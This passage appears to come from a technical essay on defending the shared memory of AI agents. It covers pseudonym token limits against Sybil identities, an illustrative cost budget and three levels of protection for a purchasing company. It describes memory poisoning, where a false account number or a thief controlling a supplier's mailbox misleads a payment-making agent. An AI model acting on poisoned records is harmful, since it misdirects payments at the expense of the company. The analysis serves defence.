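If a website accepts several issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, the number N of visitors that one person can pretend to be in that period is

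N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

This bound requires honest issuers as well as the one-pseudonym limit that wallets still lack.

The monthly limit on tokens per person restricts spam better than it protects votes. Suppose a community memory accepts two issuers, each of which gives a person five tokens a month. Two dishonest people could appear as 20 contributors in a month and 240 in a year. The guarantee by Jiang and colleagues depends on how many identities an attacker has ever controlled, so a requirement of 14 endorsements would fail within the first month. Even with one issuer and one token per person each month, the two people would have 24 identities after a year.

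A lasting pseudonym that worked only in that memory would solve this problem. The community could count each person once and withdraw all of a dishonest contributor's records without learning their name. Porcelli describes site-specific pseudonyms as part of an ideal design, but these pseudonyms change with each period. Current wallets also let people delete a pseudonym and get a new one, so a blocked contributor could return. Any such scheme also excludes people who lack the required document, and nothing stops people from renting out their credentials.

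Anonymous records can still be useful as long as they can't trigger actions, like other unverified records. For example, an anonymous tip about bribery could prompt Alice to investigate.

### An illustrative budget

The following figures are assumptions for the purchasing company, chosen to show how the costs compare. The yearly totals use 365 days for machines and 250 working days for people.

| Item | Assumption | Per day | Per year |
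|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 2,000 writes at 50 microseconds | 0.1 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Storing signatures | 64 bytes per write | 128 KB | 47 MB |
| Confirmations | 12 at 30 seconds | 6 minutes | 25 hours |
| Calls to suppliers | One of 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 42 hours |
| Set-up | 20 working days, once | – | 160 hours in the first year |

The computing requirements stay small under much less favourable assumptions. At the 214 microseconds Ouyang and Hou measured for a complete write, the daily total is still under half a second. If the company stored a full three-step history from *CONTINUITY* with every record, it would need about 9 GB a year. Having a model spend two seconds judging each write would take 67 minutes of computing a day.

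The time people spend varies more. If the assistant asked about all 60 consequential actions, confirmations would take 30 minutes a day instead of six, and people would probably read each prompt less carefully. Calls to suppliers take more time than the prompts, but they are the most likely to expose a thief who controls a supplier's mailbox.

### Three levels of protection

The company doesn't have to buy all of this at once. The table compares three levels, using the same 60 actions a day. Eighteen of them depend on an outside value, and the registry and the bank can together vouch for the value in six of those.

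| Level | Main cost | Confirmations per day | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores only | Users can't learn from one another | None | Passwords, personal preferences, private notes |
| Verified users and agents | New credentials and memory software | 18 | Shared work knowledge, colleagues with different rights |
| Signed sources as well | Source lists, keys and stored originals | 12 | Payments and other actions based on outside data |

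Separate stores take little work to add if employees already log in, and they prevent most mix-ups between users. They suit an assistant that drafts text or remembers each person's habits. However, they lose most of the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured with shared memory. They also don't stop an agent from using a false account number in Bob's own store, so an agent that can make payments needs more protection.

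Verifying users and agents lets the company share records, distinguish Alice's authority from Bob's, and find a thief's records after a break-in. This level suits a team whose main risks are honest mistakes, overstepped permissions and stolen accounts. It can't confirm anything that comes from outside, so a person has to decide on all 18 actions. That person is the only safeguard against a false account number, and Yan's results suggest that this safeguard is weak.

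Signed sources take more work to set up but reduce the number of prompts, because the registry and the bank can together approve six actions. At 30 seconds per prompt, that saves only about 12 hours a year, which may not justify the set-up. The stronger reason to add them is that a thief would have to deceive more than one tired employee, and a single wrong payment could cost far more than the staff time.

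The purchasing company can use a different level for each kind of record. It can keep passwords in separate stores, share delivery notes under verified names, and require verified sources only for payment details. It then needs reliable proof of origin from only two services, the registry and the bank. The thousands of other pages that the research agent reads can remain unsigned.
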